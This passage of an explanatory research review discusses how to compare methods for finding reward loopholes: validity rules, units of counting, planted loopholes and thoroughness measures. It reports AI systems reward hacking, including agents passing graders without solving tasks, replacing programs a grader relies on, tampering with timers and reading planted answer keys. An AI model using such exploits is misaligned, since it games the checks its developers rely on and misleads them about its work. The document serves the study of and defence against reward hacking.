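# Counting, deduplicating and weighting findings when methods for finding reward loopholes are compared

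## What a reward-loophole trial compares

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and shifting it towards behaviour that earns a higher total score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard form. A reward function takes the current state of the world, the action and the next state, and returns a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over one run. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and one policy is better than another if its expected return is higher. For language models, the reward often comes from automatic tests that the model's program has to pass, or from a second model that grades the answer. A training environment is a task packaged with its tools and its grading.

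Designers can rarely write down in full what they want a system to do, such as drive safely or produce a working program. They instead reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the goal. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the goal.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. In training, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way.

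*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse cleaning above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these at 1 and 2. The paper also proves that when the set includes all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

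That result makes it hard to compare methods of finding loopholes. Almost every practical reward is hackable, so a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish between methods, and the definition provides no number to use instead. If one pair of policies meets the definition, small changes to either will usually produce endless others, so findings can be counted only after someone groups these behaviours into items. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also leaves open whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold for deciding this, under which optimising a proxy is reward hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator.

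A reward loophole is a gap between what a reward function rewards and what its designers want, which a system could exploit to score highly. An enumeration method is a procedure for listing such gaps, ideally before training starts. AI companies now have a practical need for these lists. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier flags as false alarms. Because environments arrive faster than people can vet them, developers have reason to ask which enumeration method finds more loopholes.

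### Structured and unstructured methods

An enumeration method is structured if it prescribes steps or prompts. The simplest version is to consider how the value of each term of the reward function in turn could rise without the outcome it stands for. Other versions use a checklist or a taxonomy of known flaws.

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on autonomous driving. In one check, the user tests whether the reward function ranks two drives in the order that people agree on. In another, the user looks for desired outcomes that the reward function leaves out. A third check is for reward shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour that is supposed to help. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. One example was a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian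 who is behaving unpredictably.

Failing any of four checks on this list is only a warning, for instance that two terms measure the same outcome or that the publication describes the problem incompletely, so the number of failed checks can exceed the number of loopholes. One check also starts from bad behaviour in trained policies, so it can't be completed before training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating reward functions, and describes the checks as hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which automates a comparable procedure for benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which developers measure AI agents. The tool takes an agent through eight classes of flaw.

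Unstructured methods don't prescribe how to search for loopholes. A group of people may brainstorm, or an AI agent may be given the task and told to look for shortcuts. For example, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and prompted them to pass the grading program without solving the task. The models could not see the program's code. They produced 3,632 successful attacks across 409 of the tasks.

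The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to such a search. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 13 types of exploit in coding problems and testing them on 13 other types. When explicitly prompted to look for exploits, a Qwen model and a GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that prompt, the GPT-OSS model still exploited about 25% of cases, while the Qwen model fell below 5%. A trial with a "free search" arm therefore needs to publish the prompt used in that arm.

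One proposal uses a whole training run to search for loopholes. The designers first train the model with a prompt that tells it to find and use unintended exploits, and to write a fixed marker and a short explanation each time it does so. Training rewards the exploits as usual, so the model gets better at finding them, and the markers make them easy to find in the transcripts. The designers can also add a bonus to the reward for each exploit they judge real and subtract a small penalty for each spurious one. They check which exploits are real, repair the environment and continue until no new exploits appear. Then they start the real run with an ordinary prompt.

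The proposer had barely tested the idea, but it worked in the one environment they tried. It probably suits exploits that a model has to reason its way to. A model that gradually learns to flatter its users may never explicitly plan to, so it would have nothing to announce. Trials are also harder to run because a model that has learned one successful exploit will announce it thousands of times.

### From raw reports to a verdict

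Each method directly produces a set of reports, where a report is one entry as a participant or tool submitted it. Getting from reports to a verdict takes seven stages: collecting the reports, checking them, choosing the unit of counting, merging duplicates, weighting what remains, adjusting for effort, and comparing the methods. Each stage involves a decision that the reports don't settle.

Before collecting reports, the organisers decide what an entry may contain and when the search ends. If the form has one line for each term of the reward, participants will tend to submit as many entries as there are terms. A participant given a blank page may instead write a single paragraph that covers four exploits (specific behaviours that each use a loophole). Data cannot settle these choices, because the organisers make them before any data are collected and they affect what is reported.

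Checking means deciding which reports describe real loopholes. To do this, scorers need to know what the designers intended, which the reward function does not contain. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable shortcuts to welcome inventions, and say that no objective way exists to tell them apart. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates laboratories, includes a test in which an agent looked for flaws in the simulation. It claimed 39, of which inspection found that 13 were true, 15 were false alarms and 11 were acceptable limits of a simulation. A more lenient rule on those 11 would have raised the agent's score from 13 to 24. In other settings, checking removes almost no reports. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) covers 24 software audits in which AI agents filed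 838 findings, and the judge rated only one false. The others were real defects but not always distinct, new or important ones, so the harder scoring decisions come at later stages.

The next choice is granularity, the level at which scorers count. They could correctly report the attacks that Zeng and colleagues collected as either 3,632 successes or 409 vulnerable tasks. Scorers can also count root causes. A root cause is the defect in the reward specification that makes one or more exploits possible, and in practice scorers identify it by the one change that blocks those exploits. Identifying a root cause takes judgement even in the boat race. Circling in the lagoon and circling somewhere else on the course would be two exploits with, presumably, one root cause. But OpenAI attributes the problem to a score that does not directly reward progress round the course, while Krakovna and colleagues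 describe the reward for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Someone who followed OpenAI's account might replace the score with a measure of progress, while someone who followed Krakovna and colleagues might let each target give its reward only once. Scorers could easily mistake two reports worded in these ways for two loopholes.

Matching means deciding whether two reports describe the same loophole, and it remains difficult after the scorers have agreed on a unit. They can count one loophole as two (a false split) or two as one (a false merge). In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether a strategy found by a model and a legal amendment that might close it concerned the same loophole. They agreed on 83% of 100 such pairs. A finding is a single item that remains to be counted after checking and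 merging.

Some findings matter more than others, so the scorers may weight them by severity (how much harm or lost value follows), by exploitability (how likely a system trained on the reward is to find and use the loophole) or by reach (the share of tasks it affects). Severity depends on what people value. Exploitability seems to be more a matter of fact, and it depends on the particular system in training as well as on the reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models against flawed graders. Models exploited the grader in 12 runs, and in only 6 of those the model first exploited the bad answer that its grader accepted most often. How often the model initially produced each bad answer also mattered.

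Comparing methods that take different kinds of effort requires a common measure. If one method takes an expert forty hours and another takes an agent one night, the scorers can compare findings per hour, per dollar or per attempt. The right measure depends on whether the eventual user is short of time, money or attempts.

The result can also depend on whether findings are counted per person or pooled across the group. Suppose that ten people use a checklist and all find the same five loopholes, while ten others search freely and each find three that nobody else finds. The checklist group has the higher average per person, 5 to 3, but the free-search group has the longer pooled list, 30 to 5. The average is more relevant to an organisation that will assign one reviewer to each reward function, and the pooled total to one that will assign ten.

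### What direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared a structured enumeration method with free search on the same reward function. Wang and colleagues had most of what such a trial needs. Their tool has a second mode that skips the class-by-class scan and tries directly to find a working exploit, but they report results only from the guided mode.

Zeng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They measured how often attacks succeed with and without a guide to publicly documented exploits. On the original version of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4% of attempts with the guide and 69.9% without it. Success was lower with the guide on KernelBench, where the task is to speed up programs for graphics processors (67.9% with, 93.1% without), and on Terminal Bench after the researchers moved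 the grading into a separate, isolated space (18.3% with, 30.1% without). Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed guidance can lose relevance as the environment changes. However, a list of known exploits is a narrower aid than a checklist of questions. The figures also don't show whether attackers found more loopholes with or without the guide, because they are success rates, and an attacker that used one exploit on fifty tasks would be counted as succeeding fifty times.

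Liu and colleagues counted distinct loopholes and gave four automated search methods the same budget of attempts. The methods searched simulated regulations, which, like reward functions, have measurable criteria and an unstated purpose. For 32 of these, Liu and colleagues took real rules that legislators or regulators had later amended, removed the amendments, and used the amendments as an answer key. Reinforcement learning recovered 61.25% of the known loopholes. A single large batch of attempts and an evolutionary search recovered nearly the same share, 53.75% and 53.44%. When only the first strategy each method discovered was counted, evolutionary search was well ahead of the single batch, 43.44% to 33.75%. Evolutionary search also had the highest severity ratings among the methods rated for severity, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to implausible strategies. None of the four methods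 works through the rules clause by clause, so the experiment compares only kinds of free search.

The trial is probably missing partly because nobody has an answer key, meaning a complete list of loopholes, for a real reward function. Without one, the scorers have to decide for themselves which entries are valid and which are duplicates.

Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from related work. Audits of AI training environments and benchmarks usually apply one method to many tasks, so they can't be used to tell which method is better, but some show how a single scoring rule can change a count. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model attack 49 programming tasks and at first obtained patches that passed the tests on 14 of them. Rajan then compared these patches with the correct fixes and found that on three tasks the supposed exploit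 was the correct fix. Excluding those three lowered the rate of vulnerable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%, with no change in the attacker or the tasks.

Researchers in three older fields have long compared search methods by what each one finds. In usability inspection, evaluators examine an interface, often against a list of design principles, to predict where users will have trouble. In software inspection, reviewers read code or design documents to find defects before anyone runs the program. In fuzzing, a tool automatically feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Researchers in these fields have compared, for example, reviewers with and without a checklist, and have had to deal with overlapping lists, trivial entries and not knowing how many problems exist in total. Duplicates are especially obvious in fuzzing, because one bug can cause many crashes.

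Studies that compare methods for finding crashes, usability problems or software defects are a better guide to counting reward loopholes than to checking them. A crash is hard to dispute, evaluators can test a predicted usability problem on users, and a reviewer can check a suspected software defect against the specification. With a reward loophole, the specification itself is in doubt, so scorers have to judge the finding against what the designers intended.

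## Deciding which reports are real loopholes

A report describes a real loophole if the system could carry out the behaviour, the behaviour would raise the system's reward, and the designers do not want it. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon meets all three conditions. A report that the boat could hit targets from outside the course would be invalid if the game keeps boats inside it, and a report that the boat could ram its rivals would be invalid if ramming earns no points. A report that the boat could take a faster line through a bend would also be invalid, because the designers would welcome that.

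The condition about reward needs to state what an exploit's score is compared with. A program that cheats on a set of tests usually gets the same full marks as a correct program, which is more than an incorrect program should get. A trial that counts an exploit only if it outscores the intended behaviour would therefore reject most loopholes in pass-or-fail graders.

Organisers also have to decide whether a trivial loophole counts as real. In *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, Andre (2000) calls a usability problem real only if users will encounter it in their work and it will affect their performance, productivity or satisfaction. A similar rule for loopholes would remove minor entries at the checking stage. Scorers who plan to weight findings by severity can keep these entries, since they will get a low weight.

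### What each kind of evidence can settle

Scorers can rely on expert judgement, a language model that reads the reports, or a demonstration in which someone runs the exploit and records the reward. Experts can consider all three conditions, including what the designers wanted, but their predictions are often wrong. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) distinguishes problems that at least one user ran into during a test from problems that an evaluator only suspects after looking at the screens. Its rule of thumb for early designs is that evaluators catch about half of the true problems and that about half of the problems they report are false.

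Experts can do much better than this. Lauesen and Musgrove also compared 17 professional evaluations of one hotel booking system, eight by inspection and nine by user tests, and found no significant differences between the two groups. They attribute the poor results in early evaluation mainly to developers explaining the screens to the evaluators, and to evaluators reviewing the design screen by screen instead of task by task.

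Experts' mistakes are more of a problem for a comparison of methods when they differ from one method to another. Andre warns that guidelines for what is real are often too vague to apply reliably, so experts may treat the lists from different methods differently. In a loophole trial, a checklist tends to produce entries in a standard form, which experts may well accept more readily than a loosely worded entry from a free search that describes the same defect.

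A language model can read far more reports than a panel of experts, but it too has to predict from text what a program will do. Rajan measured how well a model does this on a related question, whether a newly written test would block a known exploit. The model answered yes 92 times. Running the tests settled 61 of these cases, and the model was wrong in 30 of those 61. In one run it reported that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks were now repaired, but execution confirmed only 1. A trial that relied on such a judge would probably favor whichever method produced the most convincing text.

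A demonstration largely settles whether a behaviour is possible and whether it raises the reward, but it can still go wrong for mundane reasons. One of Rajan's scripts silently dropped any part of a patch that did not fit the existing code, then ran the tests anyway. Rajan now makes the run stop with an error if any part fails to apply.

Requiring a demonstration favours methods that end in running code, such as an AI agent attacking a grader. Suppose a reviewer with a checklist reports that a driving reward function ignores passenger comfort. The reviewer may be right, but nobody can demonstrate the exploit until someone has trained a car on that reward. Scorers who treat every undemonstrated report as false penalise the methods that people can use before training.

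Undecided cases can outnumber confirmed ones even in code. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark that its maintainers had recently repaired, and confirmed exploits on 23. Another 35 tasks accepted a patch that Rajan's checks could not show to be right or wrong. Rajan's rate is 23% because it excludes these cases, and including all of them would raise it to 58%. A trial can make this choice visible by reporting undecided entries separately for each method.

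The organisers also have to define what counts as a demonstration. Rajan compared two ways of testing the graders for a set of scientific tasks. In one, an AI agent had an hour per task to find a way past the grader without reading its tests, and it succeeded on none of the 61 tasks it finished. In the other, a script corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks in a fixed series of ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted the results. Five graders accepted outputs that they should have rejected. The agent had attempted four of those five tasks without success.

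If a valid report only has to show that the grader accepts a wrong answer, the script found five loopholes and the other method found none. If the report must also include an attack that an agent carried out from inside the task, the script found none. The looser rule makes sense for people who want a sound grader, and the stricter one for people who want to know what their current model will exploit.

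### Checking exploits against a correct fix

Demonstrating a behaviour doesn't show that the designers object to it. This is somewhat easier to judge for programming tasks, because many of them come with a reference fix, the change the project's own developers made to solve the problem.

The 49 tasks that Rajan audited come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problem reports from open-source software. For each task, the attacking model received the problem report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a label that ruled out this fix as the exploit. The model could propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of 127 patches, 25 passed. They covered 14 of the 49 tasks, which gives the first rate of 28.6%.

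Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference fix in two stages. The first stage compares their text, ignoring spacing and comments. It caught the three tasks that Rajan excluded, including one where the patch differed from the reference fix only in how a line was written. In the second stage, another model writes a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of these the problem report describes. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to discard inputs whose results vary by chance, and once on the patch. The patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference fix's on any remaining input. Of the 20 patches that reached this stage, 18 behaved differently from the reference fix. All 11 remaining tasks had at least one such patch, which gives the corrected rate of 22.4%.

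The mistake is much more common when the attacker can't see the reference fix. Rajan repeated the attack three times with a newer model and without the 30 lines. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 (31%) were the reference fix. With the lines included, only 6 of the same model's 141 passing patches (4%) were the fix. The model's own titles often made this clear, and one described the patch as a "minimal true fix". When a fix is small, it is often the shortest patch that passes the tests, although Rajan notes that the model may also have memorised some of these public tasks.

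This matters whenever the methods in a trial have different access to the answers. If only one group of searchers can see the reference solutions, a trial that counts every passing attempt as a loophole will inflate the other group's score. Organisers could give both groups the same access, but they would still need the check because some of the 4% would remain.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't necessarily wrong, since many problems have several good solutions. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the problem report describes, the rate fell again, to 4 of 49 tasks (8.2%). Counting only patches that a person had read and labelled as hacks gave 8 of 49 (16.3%). The rate for the same attack on the same tasks is therefore 28.6%, 22.4%, 16.3% or 8.2%, depending on the definition of a valid exploit.

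Rajan also applied the check to programs that had been used to train a coding model. These programs were selected because they passed their tests, so the tests served as the reward. Of 873 programs whose text differed from the reference fix, 530 behaved differently on some input, including 169 that did so on an input the problem report describes. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model mostly agreed about the 60, but no person labelled any of the programs. Of the 91 judged harmless, 15 followed the problem report more closely than the reference fix did. The reference fix is only a proxy for what the designers want, though a much better one than the tests.

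Most reward functions outside programming have no reference fix. For a driving reward, organisers could ask the designers, before they see any reports, to write down the behaviour they want and some behaviours they would reject. Otherwise, designers who read a surprising report may decide that they never minded the behaviour it describes.

### Thoroughness and validity

Once the scorers have decided which reports are real, they can ask how many of the existing loopholes a method found and how much of its output was worth reading. Hartson, Andre and Williges (2003), in *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods*, took up the same questions in usability research, where practitioners had many methods to choose from and little understanding of what each could do. Andre's dissertation, which Hartson and Williges supervised, gives the definitions and credits the first two to a 1997 paper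 by Sears. For loopholes they become:

- Thoroughness = real loopholes found ÷ real loopholes that exist
- Validity = real reports ÷ all reports
- Effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

Thoroughness and validity correspond to recall and precision, the standard measures for search engines. In Andre's example, an interface has 20 real problems and a method reports 30 problems, of which 10 are real. The method's thoroughness is 10/20 = 0.50, its validity is 10/30 = 0.33, and its effectiveness is 0.50 × 0.33, or about 0.17.

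An invented trial shows how much the validity rule can affect the counts. Suppose a reward function has 20 loopholes under a strict rule. A checklist produces 30 reports and free search produces 10, and each report describes something different. Six of the checklist's reports describe behaviour that the designers mildly dislike but could tolerate. The strict rule rejects these six, but a lenient rule accepts them and so raises the number of existing loopholes to 26.

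| Rule | Method | Reports | Real | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Checklist | 30 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Strict | Free search | 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Lenient | Checklist | 30 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Lenient | Free search | 10 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Free search scores higher on effectiveness under the strict rule, but the checklist scores higher under the lenient one. Each method's list of reports is the same under both rules, so the winner changes only because the rules treat the six disputed reports differently. The checklist is more thorough under either rule, so organisers who cared only about thoroughness would not see a reversal.

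Multiplying validity by thoroughness lowers the score equally when either one is halved, but for reward loopholes the two losses are often not equally bad. If an engineer can dismiss a false report in ten minutes while a missed loophole spoils a week of training, thoroughness should count for much more than validity. Once there are thousands of false reports, validity matters more. Publishing both measures is safer than publishing only their product.

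A method's position on this trade-off also depends on its instructions. Andre conjectures that as a method becomes more sensitive to possible problems, its thoroughness rises and its validity falls. People who are told to report anything suspicious will look more thorough but less careful than people who are told to report only what they are sure of. Both groups in a trial therefore need the same instruction about how sure to be before reporting a loophole, or the trial may measure the effect of the instructions instead of the method.

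### Estimating how many loopholes exist

Calculating validity requires only the reports and a rule for judging them, but calculating thoroughness also requires the total number of real loopholes, which nobody knows for a practical reward function. Andre compares this with weapons testing, where commanders want to know whether an aircraft will win a battle but can only measure things like its speed, altitude and accuracy beforehand. Researchers similarly have to replace the full list of problems with a list they can obtain.

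The easiest list to build is the pool of everything that the methods in the trial found. Andre objects that if every report goes into the pool, every report matches something in it, so each method has a validity of 100% by definition. A pooled list is therefore usable only after someone has removed the false reports by a separate check.

Even a clean pool leaves out any loophole that every method missed. Suppose the checklist finds 12 real loopholes and free search finds 8, with 4 found by both. The pool then contains 16, so thoroughness is 0.75 for the checklist and 0.50 for free search. If 40 loopholes exist, the true figures are 0.30 and 0.20. The checklist is still one and a half times as thorough as free search, because both figures have the same denominator, but an organisation that relied on the pooled figures would badly overestimate its safety.

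The ranking can also change if organisers average thoroughness over several reward functions. Suppose that on one function the checklist finds 4 loopholes, free search finds 2, and the pool holds 5. On another, the checklist finds 10, free search finds 14, and the pool holds 20. The checklist has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.55. But if the first function really has 50 loopholes and the second has 20, the true averages are 0.29 for the checklist and 0.37 for free search. Measuring against the pool gave too much weight to the checklist's lead on the first function, where both methods missed nearly all the loopholes.

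If each of *n* searchers independently finds any given loophole with probability *p*, the pool will contain on average a share 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of all loopholes. Andre cites studies of usability evaluation with average detection rates from 0.16 to 0.42. With five searchers, the pool would contain about 58% of the problems at the lower rate and 93% at the higher. Some loopholes are also harder to find than others, and the pool will mostly be missing those.

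Usability researchers often avoid pooling by testing the interface on users in a laboratory and using the problems those users encounter as the reference list. The nearest equivalent for a reward function would be to train a system on it and record the loopholes that the system uses. That list would be independent of both methods being compared, but it would be expensive to produce and would include only the loopholes that one system found.

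### Planted loopholes

Organisers can instead insert loopholes on purpose and count how many each method finds. They then know the total, at least for the loopholes they planted. Andre reports that many usability researchers distrust this approach because the outcome depends heavily on the skill of whoever invents the problems, and invented problems rarely vary as much as real ones.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted two shortcuts, a copy of the solution and a copy of the tests, in each of 89 command-line tasks. Both were in a folder that the agent could open, and a monitor recorded every access to them, so detection needs no judge and each flag corresponds to a real access. But if an agent cheats by any other route, the benchmark records it as not hacking, so Roth and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds.

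The ranking can also depend on which loopholes are planted. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by writing code specially for the tests. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted shortcuts and least often on ImpossibleBench. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four hacked more than 2% of the time. These figures measure how often a model uses a shortcut, not how many loopholes it can list, but a trial of enumeration methods would probably have the same weakness. For example, a checklist with a question about leaked files would do very well if the organisers had planted leaked files.

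Planting a loophole doesn't remove the question of intent either. Roth and colleagues left a note in the folder that describes the files as reference solutions and tests for checking the benchmark, but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run with no warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitor counts this as a hack, but some designers would call it a reasonable use of the materials provided, unless they had told the agent not to read them.

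A planted environment can also contain loopholes that nobody planted. EleutherAI gave each of its 26 exploit types a flawed grader and added one secure grader for comparison. In one training run, many programs that passed the flawed grader and failed the secure one looked like uses of the planted exploit but were honest attempts with bugs. They passed because the flawed grader tested too little. A scorer could count this weak testing as a real loophole, since wrong programs were rewarded, even though it wasn't on the list of planted ones. Trials with planted loopholes need a rule for such cases that doesn't treat every report off the list as false.

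The most direct tests of whether planted defects resemble natural ones come from fuzzing research. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The programs contained 50 documented natural bugs and many artificial ones, most inserted by a tool called LAVA. The fuzzers found large numbers of artificial bugs but none of the natural ones.

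Bundt and colleagues think the location of the bugs may explain this. LAVA follows a program as it processes a sample input and inserts bugs along the way, so they end up close to code that fuzzers reach easily. Natural bugs tend to be farther from such code. How bugs are planted can matter more than how fuzzers search for them. In one version of a program that reads JSON data, the fuzzers together found all 137 artificial bugs, while in a JPEG decoder they found 1 of 97. In the decoder, the tool had placed bugs at the edge of the code that earlier runs had covered, with no guarantee that any input could trigger them.

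There is still a case for planting loopholes, because natural bugs with a known cause are scarce. Lists of known bugs are biased too, as Bundt and colleagues point out, because they favour tools similar to those that found the bugs. The legal amendments that Liu and colleagues used as an answer key have the same limitation, since legislators can only close loopholes that somebody has noticed. Fuzzing researchers usually report results on both artificial and natural bugs. A loophole trial could do the same by combining planted loopholes with ones that developers found earlier in real environments and then restored. The people planting loopholes should not have seen the checklist, or they may plant one for each question on it.

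### Experiments with known lists

Software inspection offers the closest precedent for comparing structured and unstructured search against a fixed list. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had 48 graduate students look for faults in requirements documents, which state what a planned program must do. Each team of three used one of three methods. Ad hoc readers searched in their own way. Checklist readers had a list of detailed questions drawn from industrial checklists. Scenario readers each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, and teammates had different procedures.

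One document described a system for monitoring water levels and the other a cruise control for cars. The experimenters had found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, all naturally occurring, and each team's score was the share of these faults it detected. Scenario teams detected more than the others, and checklist teams did no better than ad hoc teams. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and got the same ranking.

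*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) reports an independent replication with the original materials. It found no evidence that scenarios worked better, so their advantage looks uncertain. It did confirm another original result, that meetings to combine the reviewers' lists did not raise the detection rate. In the original team's experiments, a checklist added nothing to ad hoc reading for either students or professionals, which is a reason to doubt that a list of questions is enough.

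The experiment doesn't show why scenarios did better. A scenario gives the reader a procedure instead of a question, but it also divides the work, so that three readers don't all search for the same faults. Free searchers who agreed to divide up the document might gain as much. The ad hoc readers weren't entirely free either, because the experimenters gave every reader a classification of fault types. None of the four measures counted false reports, so the experiment compared thoroughness but not validity. A method that made people report everything they doubted would not have scored lower for the false reports.

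Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured both in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The technique, STRIDE, is a procedure for threat modelling, or listing in advance what an attacker could do to a system. The analyst draws a diagram of how data move through the system and matches each element to six kinds of threat, such as tampering or denial of service. A catalogue then gives specific threats to consider for each match. Over three years, 57 master's students did this task. In the first two years, 10 teams analysed a digital publishing system without security controls and reported 260 threats, of which 211 were correct.

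The teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36, so their reports were mostly right but they missed nearly two thirds of the threats they should have found. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls and scored 0.76 for precision and 0.31 for recall. Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. No group used another method, so the study can't show whether free search would have done better or worse.

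The recall figure also depends on where the total came from. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked if it was in STRIDE's own catalogue, applied to the system and was missing from the team's report. They counted a reported threat as correct only if it clearly matched a catalogue entry, applied under the stated security assumptions and had a realistic description. These rules suit a study of how well people carry out STRIDE, but they would be unfair in a comparison with free search. If a free searcher found a real threat that was not in the catalogue, it would add nothing to their recall and would lower their precision because it would count as a false report. A trial of loophole methods would be unfair in the same way if it used its own checklist's categories as the answer key. Its organisers would need to judge reports outside the checklist on their merits and add the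 real ones to the total for both methods.

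## Choosing what counts as one loophole

Before scorers can total the real loopholes a method found, they have to decide what counts as one. They can count reports, exploits, root causes, affected tasks or classes, and the same evidence can give very different totals. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) first released the 3,632 successful attacks that Zeng and colleagues also report. These attacks cover 957 task-model pairings, 331 tasks and 11 categories of exploit. None of these figures is the number of separate defects in the graders, because Bercovich and colleagues did not group the attacks by root cause.

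### From reports to classes

Reports need no grouping because each separate submission counts as a different one, but counting them favours methods that produce more submissions. Participants can raise their totals by splitting one idea into several entries or by rewording it and submitting it again. When an AI agent does the searching, a report is usually one successful run, so the total depends on how many runs the organisers pay for. In the final stage of their search, Bercovich and colleagues made 6,289 attempts, of which 3,632 succeeded, an average of about 11 successes per task. Twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many successes without necessarily revealing a new way to cheat.

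Two reports describe the same exploit if the system does the same thing in both, but whether it does depends on how much detail the scorers ignore. Scoring by the number of exploits rewards people for working out variations, and they can inflate the count by changing a detail that doesn't matter. Zeng and colleagues gave some of their attackers a guide that lists eight publicly documented exploits. In six of them, the attacker replaces a program that the grader relies on. These six differ mainly in which program the attacker replaces, so a scorer could count them as six exploits or as one.

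Researchers don't use the word "exploit" consistently. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) call a single successful attack an exploit in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Four months later, the same six people, writing with Zeng and one other colleague, used the word for the mechanism behind an attack. Thousands of exploits under the first definition could be a few dozen under the second.

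Counting by root cause treats all exploits that one change would block as one loophole. This rewards finding separate defects, so it suits people who intend to fix them. A participant can inflate the count by proposing a narrow fix for each exploit when one broader fix would block them all.

If the unit is the affected task, each task counts once, however many exploits work on it. This favours exploits that work on many tasks, and the total is easy to inflate by reusing one exploit on every task that has the same grader. KernelBench has 100 tasks at its first level, all with one grader that checks a program's results and then times it. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent that tampers with the timer can fake a speed-up on every task at once. A trial would then record 100 affected tasks for a single root cause. Counting affected tasks is also useless when a trial covers only one reward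 function, because no method can score more than one.

Classes are the coarsest unit. Two findings count as one if they belong to the same category of a taxonomy, so the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported would count as eight at most. Counting by class rewards breadth, so participants who know the taxonomy can inflate their totals by submitting one trivial entry for each class, or by wording an entry so that it seems to belong to several.

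Overlapping classes complicate counting even when nobody is trying to inflate the results. Bercovich and colleagues let each attack carry more than one of their 11 labels, which produced 6,447 label assignments, or about 1.8 per attack. The most common label, for programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic, applies to 2,243 attacks, which is 62% of the attacks but only 35% of the label assignments. The labels also describe different aspects of an attack, so one attack could easily be labelled for reading the answer key, for making up the expected output, and for presenting the exploit as legitimate behaviour (a label that applies to 38 attacks).

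### Variation and breadth

Scorers can use a fine unit and count every exploit, or use a coarse unit and count only root causes. A method that finds *r* root causes and an average of *v* exploits for each scores *r* × *v* in exploits and *r* in root causes. Counting exploits therefore favors methods with a high *v*, which find many variations on each root cause.

Suppose we run free search and the checklist on the same ten tasks. Free search finds a defect in a grader that all ten tasks share, and 12 ways to exploit it. It also finds three other defects, with one exploit each. The checklist misses the shared defect but finds nine others in six of the tasks, again with one exploit each.

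| Unit | Free search | Checklist |
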